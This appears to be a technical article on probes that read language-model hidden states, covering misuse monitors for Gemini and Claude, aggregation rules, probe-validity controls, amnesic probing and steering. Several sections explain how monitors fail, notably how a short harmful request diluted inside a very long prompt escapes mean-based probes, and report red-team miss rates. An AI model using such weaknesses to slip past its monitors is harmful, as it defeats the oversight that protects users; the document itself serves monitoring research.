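In a 400-token text, the request raises the mean by 0.45σ. Noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.05σ, so the request is easy to detect. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the same request raises the mean by only 0.0002σ, while the noise is about 0.001σ. The AUROC falls from nearly 1 to about 0.55. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap almost completely.

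When a monitor uses the maximum token score with a threshold of 4.5σ, a single harmless token exceeds the threshold with a probability of about 3.4 in a million. A harmless text of 400 tokens therefore triggers a false alarm 0.14% of the time. A harmless text of 900,000 tokens contains about three tokens above the threshold on average, and about 95% of harmless texts of that length contain at least one.

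The maximum can still detect the attack if its threshold is raised. A threshold of about 5.9σ would bring the false alarm rate on long texts back to roughly 0.14%, and at least one of 30 tokens raised by 6σ would almost certainly still exceed it. In this idealised case, the threshold could be chosen using long harmless texts, which are much easier to collect than long attacks. This would probably work less well on real scores. If strange code occasionally scores far higher than would be expected under a normal distribution, the threshold has to rise further, and the monitor may start to miss attacks.

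The attention probe fails for a reason similar to the mean's. For the 30 tokens to receive half the total weight, their query scores must exceed those of the other tokens by 2.5 in a 400-token text but by 10.3 in a text of 900,000. Training on short texts gives the probe little reason to learn such a large gap. With a gap of 2.5, the harmful request would get only 0.04% of the weight in the long text. (Kramár and colleagues describe the attention probe as "overtriggering" on long inputs, but in their results it missed most attacks and raised no false alarms.)

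### Averaging over a few tokens at a time

One remedy is to average over short stretches of text and keep the highest result. The moving-average probe starts from an ordinary mean probe. If s_j = w·h_j is the score of token j, it computes

e_j = αs_j + (1 − α)e_{j−1}, with e_0 = 0

and uses the highest e_j as the score of the text. With α = 0.5, the newest token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Token scores of 0, 4, 4 and 0 give moving averages of 0, 2, 3 and 1.5, so the text scores 3. A single 4 among zeros would score only 2.

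This smoothing reduces independent noise only as much as averaging three tokens would, from σ to 0.58σ, so the highest value still rises noticeably with input length. The probe's weights were also trained on averages, so they may suit single tokens poorly, as described earlier. Both problems probably contributed to its 13.55% false alarm rate.

MultiMax takes a separate maximum for each of several heads. A small neural network first turns each hidden state h_j into a shorter vector y_j, and the score is

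s = Σ_k max_j (v_k·y_j)

where v_k is the value vector of head k. Each head can pick a different token. But each head's maximum tends to rise with length, and the score adds all these rises together.

MultiMax had a false alarm rate of 82.14% with 20 heads, but a version with fewer heads had a rate of 7.76%. This may be because random differences between heads partly cancel when their scores are summed, while the rise in scores with text length does not. With many heads, nearly all long texts would then fall on the same side of the threshold, in this case the wrong one. Results also varied a lot between random starts, so the number of heads may not fully explain the difference.

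The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, applies attention within windows of ten tokens. For one head with query q and value vector v, the window ending at token t scores

r_t = Σ_{j=t−9}^{t} exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ_{j=t−9}^{t} exp(q·y_j)

and the text gets the highest r_t. The selected probe has ten heads.

In this design, each token shares weight with only nine others, however long the text is. With equal weights, a ten-token average reduces independent noise to 0.32σ, while a window inside the 30-token request still averages 6σ. A threshold of 3σ is then 9.5 standard deviations above the noise, so even 900,000 harmless windows would practically never reach it. Noise in neighbouring tokens is correlated in practice, so the real benefit is smaller. The method still takes little compute, because a monitor has to keep only the scores of the last ten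 tokens and the highest result so far.

Training the ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked about as well, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones, mostly because of memory. At 16 kilobytes per hidden state, as in the earlier example, one layer's hidden states for a single 900,000-token prompt take up about 15 gigabytes. The researchers could not fit all the hidden states in their processors' memory, so they had to keep moving data in and out. Training a mean probe would avoid this problem, but dilution would remain.

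Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score well. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe, and arrived at designs resembling MultiMax. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.72%. The probe was trained only on short texts, but the search used some long texts to score the designs, so the result is weaker evidence that probes can generalise from short texts alone.

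### How far the Gemini results generalise

There is strong evidence that windows and maxima help on very long inputs, because the differences are huge and can be predicted from the arithmetic. The ranking of the better designs is much less certain. Kramár and colleagues resampled their 100 random starts to compare designs. Rolling attention beat the mean every time, ordinary attention more than 99.6% of the time, and the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. These percentages reflect differences between random starts and don't account for the small size of some test sets.

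No design was best on every test. The table shows three of the other tests. In it, "jailbreaks" are known ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and the harmless conversations are about security.

| Probe | Jailbreaks missed | New automated attacks missed | False alarms on harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.48% | 47.56% | 8.20% |
| Attention | 2.40% | 43.39% | 3.28% |
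| Maximum of a moving average | 2.95% | 14.15% | 75.41% |
| Rolling attention | 2.41% | 42.46% | 11.48% |

The moving average caught most of the new automated attacks, but it also flagged three quarters of harmless security conversations, so it would be of little use to a security team. Rolling attention looks better balanced, but it missed more than two fifths of the new attacks. An attacker who could keep trying would probably evade it more often.

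The study's overall error figures also need to be read with care, because the stated formula gives a missed attack a weight of 5 but the printed totals fit a weight of 2. In the printed totals, the mean has a lower error (6.18%) than the moving average (8.63%). Recalculating with a weight of 5 reverses their order, giving about 12.3% for the mean and 8.5% for the moving average. The selected probe still has the lowest error of the three, at 4.2%.

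Comparisons with language models are just as sensitive to the error weights. Kramár and colleagues write that one version of the rolling attention probe beat all the language models they tested. In their main table, though, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have overall errors of 2.04% and 2.21%, and the best probe trained on short texts has 2.50%. Under another weighting in the appendix, which puts less emphasis on missed attacks, the rolling probes do slightly better than both. The best probes seem to have been roughly as good as these models at this task, for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

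The training settings discussed earlier may have made the mean probe a weak baseline. It missed 13.69% of short attacks, compared with 8.58% for the selected probe, and better training might have improved its results on these and on jailbreaks. Better training could hardly have helped on long inputs, where averaging leaves almost none of the signal.

The main results cover only one kind of misuse and one model, and the long prompts are artificial. A real long prompt might contain harmful material throughout, for example if someone uploads an entire malicious program. Averaging would do much better on such a prompt than it did here.

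In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues tested the designs on ordinary datasets of short texts about news, ethics and truthfulness, using Gemma-2 9B. The training and test texts came from the same sources.

| Probe | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention | 0.983 |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 0.983 |
| MultiMax | 0.979 |
| Rolling attention | 0.979 |
| Logistic regression, from earlier work | 0.951 |

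Ordinary attention matched the best design here, though it had failed on long prompts. The top four designs performed almost equally well, so rolling attention loses little performance on short texts, but these results are no reason to prefer it.

### The same weights, averaged in two ways

The moving-average probe comes from an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons. They trained them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and tested them on about 6,500 harmful prompts from other sources, along with harmless ones.

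They compared three probes with different aggregation rules. The first averages the hidden states in both training and use. The second, the moving-average probe, uses the same trained weights but applies the sigmoid to each token's score and then takes the highest moving average. The third, the suffix probe, appends a question asking whether the text contains harmful biological information and reads the last token's hidden state.

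The sigmoid caps each token's score at 1, so with α = 0.5, one extreme token can raise the moving average from 0 to at most 0.5, and two in a row can raise it to at most 0.75. A very high score therefore requires several high-scoring tokens close together. Token scores vary much more than averages, so the researchers also needed strong regularisation when training the mean probe for this use.

They compared the probes with separately trained language models of various sizes, using the logarithmic version of AUROC described earlier. The mean probe did worse than the smallest of these models, which costs about 0.6% as much to run as the protected model. The moving-average and suffix probes did about equally well, with scores between those of the models that cost 2% and 9% as much.

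This is clearer evidence about the effect of aggregation than the Gemini table. The mean and moving-average probes share the same weights, so differences in training cannot explain the gap. A badly chosen threshold cannot explain it either, because AUROC covers a range of thresholds. The mean probe's weights contained useful information about single tokens, and averaging over the prompt diluted it.

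Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried retraining only the last layer of a copy of the protected model. This did about as well as a classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the model, but added only one layer of computation. When a probe is not accurate enough, retraining the last layer may be a better next step than using a more elaborate aggregation rule.

None of these classifiers was tested against people trying to defeat it. The test included attacks from an earlier red-teaming exercise (an organised attempt to break a system's safeguards), but its participants were attacking other classifiers.

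### Training a probe to watch a response as it grows

A monitor that checks a model's answer as it is generated must update its score before the answer is complete, so it cannot wait to average over the whole answer. The training labels, however, apply only to whole conversations. Suppose a harmful and a harmless conversation begin with the same innocent paragraph. If every token gets the label of its conversation, the same hidden states appear once as positive and once as negative, and training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on harmless text.

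Cunningham, Wei and colleagues address this by changing how training weights the tokens. They join each token's hidden states from all layers into one long vector h_t and average the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

m_t = (1/16) Σ_{k=0}^{15} (w·h_{t−k} + b)

Training then minimises a weighted sum of the logistic penalties on these averages,

Σ_t a_t ℓ(y, m_t), with a_t = exp(m_t/τ) / Σ_i exp(m_i/τ)

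where y is the label of the whole conversation and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. This differs from the softmax probe described earlier, which uses similar weights to combine token scores into a single score.

A conversation might have window scores of −3, −3 and 3. If it is harmful, equal weights give an average penalty of 2.05, mostly because the probe gave low scores to the harmless beginning. Softmax weighting puts 99.5% of the weight on the last window, which reduces the penalty to 0.06. If the conversation is harmless, softmax weighting raises the penalty from 1.05 to 3.03. Training therefore adds little penalty for low scores early in a harmful conversation but a large one for even a single confident false alarm, which would cut off a harmless answer in deployment.

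During use, the researchers replace the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores. With α of about 0.12, it reduces independent noise as much as the window does. A single high value at any point flags the conversation, so the monitor in effect takes a maximum over time, and its false alarm rate can still rise with conversation length.

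The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming of Claude models, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations from a public collection. About 1.4% of attacks then succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Using fewer layers made the probe worse, as did removing either the window or the softmax weights, and removing both was worst. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The tests also cut inputs off at 20,000 tokens, so they don't show how the probe performs on inputs of 900,000 tokens.

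### Pairing a probe with a language model

Both companies also tested the arrangement that McKenzie and colleagues suggested, in which a probe decides which cases a language model sees. If the probe costs C₁ per input, the language model C₂, and the probe passes on a fraction f of the inputs, the average cost is

C₁ + fC₂

Suppose the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the protected model, and the second classifier uses as much as the model itself. If the probe passes on 5% of inputs, monitoring adds 5.1% to the compute, compared with 100% if the classifier runs on every input. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that using a probe as the first stage could reduce the compute needed for monitoring more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. The moving-average probe was the best first stage when monitoring was limited to less than 5% of the largest classifier's compute.

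In this two-stage design, the probe can only clear an input or pass it to a language model. The probe can raise many false alarms because the language model can correct them, but an attack that the probe clears never reaches the language model. If the probe catches 90% of attacks, the whole system cannot catch more than 90%. The threshold for passing on an input should therefore be much lower than one for refusing a request.

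Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead. The probe clears inputs with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the evidence for the cost saving is much stronger than the evidence for the lower error.

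Combining a probe with a separate classifier can improve accuracy because they tend to make different mistakes. In tests by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The researchers chose the best averaging weights on the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well.

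Their final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses both ideas. The probe runs on every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For that traffic, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation when applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

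The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
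| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The large drop in compute is easy to explain. The probe contributed less to the drop in refusals than Anthropic's announcement might suggest. The announcement compares 0.05% with the 0.38% that the original system added, but in this table the two systems immediately before the probe refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

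The evidence of greater robustness is thin because successful attacks were rare. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the oldest system in the table. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. No participant found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Participants had also found none against the system with two language-model classifiers, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

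## What a probe's accuracy shows about the model

Suppose a probe on averaged hidden states separates deceptive from honest customer-service replies with 90% accuracy on new texts. People draw at least three conclusions from a result like this, and each needs its own evidence.

- **The information is decodable.** A linear classifier can predict the label from the averaged hidden states. Accuracy on held-out texts is enough to establish this.
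- **The model represents deception as such**, and not just something that accompanies it in these texts, such as the subject of refunds. This needs tests in which deception and its usual companions come apart.
- **The model uses the information.** This needs an experiment that changes the hidden states and measures the effect on the model's output.

An accurate probe shows that a concept can be decoded from a model's hidden states, which is a modest claim. If people can label a text by reading it, hidden states that preserved the whole text would contain the label too, and the probe's accuracy would show only how easily a classifier can extract it. Decodability may still be enough for a monitor, as long as the cue the probe relies on keeps accompanying the concept in deployment, but it doesn't establish that a model knows it is deceiving someone.

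### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

The main objection to probing is that a flexible classifier with enough examples can learn almost any labelling from hidden states that preserve the text. High accuracy may therefore reflect what the classifier learned from the labels rather than how the model organises the information.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well a probe can do by memorising words. In the main task, the probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 grammatical tags, such as "singular noun". In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is given a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. If "refund" is given "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is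 its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences, using the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

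The large non-linear probe beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by more than 20 on the random tags, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised tags, getting 71% of the random ones right. Using far fewer hidden units reliably raised selectivity, but dropout, a popular remedy that switches off random units during training, did not.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The first layer is closer to the input words, so the probe's slightly higher accuracy there may come from words being easier to recognise.

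*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language, because a word such as "love" must be either always a noun or always a verb, and that the best way to solve them is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the concern that the hidden states themselves may help with the random task.

A random tag depends only on the word it is assigned to, and hidden states encode which word that is. The paper's own method, which prompts the model for the tags, had 74.48% accuracy on the random tags, only 19.80 points lower than on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison by this measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

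Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of these debates, that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. With mean-aggregated probes, the difficulty is that if every text gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new texts. Control accuracy is then about 50% for every probe, so selectivity adds no information to ordinary accuracy.

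In a control task for whole texts, the random labels must depend on something that recurs in new texts. For example, all texts with the same source, topic or template could get the same random label. A probe that does well on this task can distinguish the sources, topics or templates, and may be relying on them in the real task too.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a similar idea to positions in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state from the chain into the model will recover the right answer. Patching works more often with states from earlier positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled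 control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they detect more than position.

### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how difficult it is to reach a probe's accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. Bob also needs the probe to decode the labels, so the total must include the bits needed to describe it.

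The simpler of their two methods includes that cost indirectly. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y_i | h_i)

where the sum covers all later labels and p comes from the latest probe at each stage.

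For example, 400 texts with two possible labels might be split into four blocks of 100. The probe for one concept gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 in the third and fourth. The probe for another concept gives 0.55, 0.7 and 0.95 in those same blocks. Both probes end up equally good, but encoding the labels takes 130 bits for the first concept and 245 for the second.

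Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. Description lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

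On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to encode. Of ten probe designs tested on these vectors, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter description length.

Description length is easy to compute for a mean-aggregated probe, because it only requires retraining a logistic regression on growing subsets of the data. But a short description shows only that the labels follow a strong pattern in the hidden states. If nearly all the deceptive texts concern refunds, the probe will learn the topic rather than deception from a handful of examples, and the description will be very short.

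Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Belinkov writes that some favour simple probes, while others argue for the most powerful one available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden states contain. A compromise is to report accuracy for probes of varying complexity. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, but that better controls allow relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another.

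### What averaging adds to the problem

In a model such as Llama, a token's vector before the first layer depends only on the token. Let e_v be the vector for vocabulary item v and f_v the share of the text's tokens that are v. The average is Σ_v f_v e_v, and a linear probe on it computes

w·z = Σ_v f_v (w·e_v)

This is a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each vocabulary item a weight and ignores word order. Deeper in the model, every layer adds something to the residual stream, so the average becomes

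z = Σ_v f_v e_v + (1/n) Σ_j u_j

where u_j is the sum of what the layers have added for token j. The word counts are still part of the sum, although later layers can partly cancel them. Even in a middle layer, then, a mean-aggregated probe may largely be counting words. This fits Adi and colleagues' finding that averaged word vectors are good at recording which words a sentence contains.

Averaging also makes faint differences that run through a whole text easier to detect. In the earlier model with independent noise, a cue that raises every token score by 0.1σ has an AUROC of 0.53 on a single token but 0.92 on the average of 400. A single threatening token whose score is raised by 6σ has an AUROC of 0.58 on the same average. If the threatening letters in a dataset come from a source with slightly more informal English, a probe trained on averages will rely more on the informality than on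 the threat.

### A misleading dataset

In an invented set of 1,000 replies to customers, half are deceptive. Ninety percent of the deceptive replies are about refunds, and 90% of the honest ones are about deliveries. Suppose the topic can be identified perfectly from the averaged hidden states, which also contain a genuine signal of deception that is correct 80% of the time, regardless of topic.

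If the topic and the sign of deception are both treated as yes-or-no cues, logistic regression adds or subtracts ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for the topic and ln 4 ≈ 1.4 for the sign. The topic always outweighs the sign, so the probe flags every reply about refunds and no reply about deliveries. The table shows how the probe performs on new replies, half of which are deceptive in each row.

| New replies | Accuracy | AUROC |
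|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as the training data | 90% | 0.95 |
| Both topics equally common in each class | 50% | 0.65 |
| Refunds only | 50% | 0.80 |

Testing with random labels would not reveal the problem. A probe trained on shuffled labels would get about 50% on new replies, which leaves a selectivity of 40 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the target property. In this example, the probe is highly selective even though its predictions depend entirely on the topic.

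The AUROC of 0.80 within one topic shows that the hidden states contain information about deception, even though the probe's accuracy on balanced data is 50%. Retraining on data with balanced topics would raise accuracy to 80%.

### Checks on the data and the model

A bag-of-words classifier would do well on this dataset, because the word "refund" alone could sort 90% of the replies. If a classifier that only counts words does about as well as a probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it uses anything beyond vocabulary. A probe that clearly does better must be using something else, though this could still be sentence structure or style. McKenzie and colleagues used a bag-of-words classifier to remove examples that were too easy.

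Matched pairs go further by keeping the topic and most of the wording the same in both classes, but they can introduce cues of their own. For example, if people wrote the honest replies and a language model rewrote them as deceptive ones, the probe may detect the rewriting model's style rather than deception.

To check separately whether a probe relies on text length, one can train a classifier on the number of tokens alone, or compute the probe's AUROC within groups of short, medium and long texts. If the AUROC is much lower within these groups than across all texts, the probe was probably using length.

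Another useful baseline is the same network with random weights. Its averaged hidden states are something like a random mixture of the word counts, and a linear probe can often still recover which words the text contains. Hewitt and Liang tested a version of ELMo with trained word vectors but untrained layers above them. A linear probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Voita and Titov found a larger gap on identifying the roles of phrases in a sentence, such as who performs an action. The trained first layer gave 91.9% accuracy and a description length of 212,000 bits, against 84.4% and 365,000 bits for a random one.

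Testing on unfamiliar data is the most direct way to check whether the probe detects the concept itself. The new texts should come from another source and include cases where the usual cues mislead, such as honest replies about refunds. For example, Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probes did much worse on real conversations than on texts like their training data. A good result on one new source is encouraging, but it's better to test on several because any one of them may contain the same accidental cue as the training data.

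### Removing the information

None of these checks shows that the model uses the information. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' hidden states.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing information and measuring the damage. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's hidden states and then removed the direction it had found. For a single direction w, this means replacing h with

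h′ = h − w(w·h)/‖w‖²

so that w·h′ = 0. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they let BERT predict words from the altered states. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, where word prediction was about 94% accurate before any removal.

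| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
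| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can decode but the model apparently doesn't use. A probe finds them with 83–85% accuracy, yet removing them doesn't harm word prediction. Part of speech does matter, because removing it harms prediction far more than removing random directions does. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing them takes 738 directions out of BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states, and removing that many random directions also severely harms prediction.

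Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and how much removing the property harmed the model's predictions. They tested only six properties, so this is weak evidence about the general relationship. But removing phrase boundaries did little harm even though probes detected them accurately, which shows that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses a property.

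The results also depend on the layer. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from middle layers, word prediction suffered more, so BERT may use this information before the last layer. The method removes only what linear classifiers can find, and may also remove related information. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) points out that such methods are also limited because they delete information rather than change its value. Changing the value would allow a more specific prediction, for instance that a model will switch from "is" to "are" if its hidden states are changed to indicate a plural subject.

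Averaging complicates causal tests of a probe because the model doesn't necessarily compute the average that the probe uses. Adding a vector v to all n hidden states shifts the average by v, but so does adding nv to just one of them, and the two changes may affect the model very differently. A causal test therefore has to specify which hidden states to change.

### Whether the best probe is the best way to steer

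Steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states, also tests whether the model uses that direction. Sadeghi and Becker asked whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best for steering. They varied the constant λ in the regularised Fisher's discriminant described earlier, whose direction approaches the difference of means as λ grows. They tested truthfulness and sentiment on a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model.

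A stronger push usually has a larger effect but also disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive rather than negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

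Detection worked best with λ near the average within-class variance per entry, where the AUROC was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, which put the probe much closer to the difference of means. The best λ was larger for steering than for detection in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 cases when the test was repeated at ten depths.

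The earlier example of Fisher's discriminant shows why this can happen. The best probe there has weights of 0.25 and 4, so adding it to a hidden state moves the second entry 16 times as far as the first, even though the class means differ by the same amount in both entries.

For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. Someone who tested only that direction could underestimate how much the model's answers depend on the concept. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction did 27–56% better. That gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the probe and steering texts matched. There is therefore good evidence that the best probe direction differs from the best steering direction for these concepts, but not for exactly which direction steers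 best. Agarwal's benchmark and Savietto and colleagues' image experiments also found that better detection did not reliably bring better steering.

Sadeghi and Becker also compared three ways of reading a text. The table gives the last-token AUROC and the change from using the maximum or mean instead.

| Concept and model | Last token | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
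| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

The maximum was significantly worse in every case, but it used directions fitted to last tokens. The researchers fitted new directions to the averaged hidden states for the mean, so that comparison is fairer. The mean was significantly worse for truthfulness in Llama and Gemma, and its small gains on sentiment were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

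### A concept that the model must not mention

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) uses mean-aggregated probes to study what happens inside a model that has to avoid a concept. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found it hard not to.

In one study, probes for each of 17 concepts were trained on sentences with the concept ("The white bear walked across the frozen landscape") and similar sentences without it. Llama-3.1-8B was then given prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone or with an instruction to include or avoid the concept. Probes on averaged hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.860 for probes on the last token's hidden state. Mentioning the concept had the largest effect at layer 1, where the average output of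 the averaged-state probe was 0.160 without any mention, 0.792 with an instruction to avoid the concept, and 0.761 with an instruction to include it.

These figures show that the concept can be decoded while the model is being told to avoid it. But "Do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear", and the average includes every token except padding. A probe trained on sentences about white bears should respond to those words, especially in an early layer. Another of the study's measurements supports this explanation. With only tokens associated with the concept in the average, the probe's output at layer 0, before the model adds any context, was 0.802 for both instructions and 0.219 without a mention of the concept.

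Ramnauth and Scassellati also tried instructions that describe the concept without naming it, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The mean probe's output at layer 1 was still 0.664. Exact repetition therefore can't be the only explanation, but related vocabulary could be, since "arctic" and "mammal" are also associated with polar bears. Similar results in Mistral and Gemma models have the same limitation.

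The model's responses are weak evidence that the forbidden concept influenced them. Their average similarity to the concept was 0.284 when the model was told to avoid it, 0.275 without that instruction, and 0.299 when the model was told to avoid something unrelated. Forbidding the concept therefore made the responses less similar to it than forbidding something unrelated did.

The reported rate of explicit mentions under suppression was zero, but the researchers excluded responses that mentioned the forbidden concept. The analysis includes 375 responses in this condition and 408 in the condition without an instruction. If the 33 missing responses were all excluded for mentioning the concept, the true rate was about 8%, close to the 10% without an instruction.

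Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may have to keep representing a concept to avoid it, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A better test would average hidden states over only the response tokens and compare the instruction to avoid white bears with a prompt that names them for an unrelated reason. One could then remove the concept's direction from the hidden states while the model writes. If the model needs that information to obey, it should mention white bears more often.
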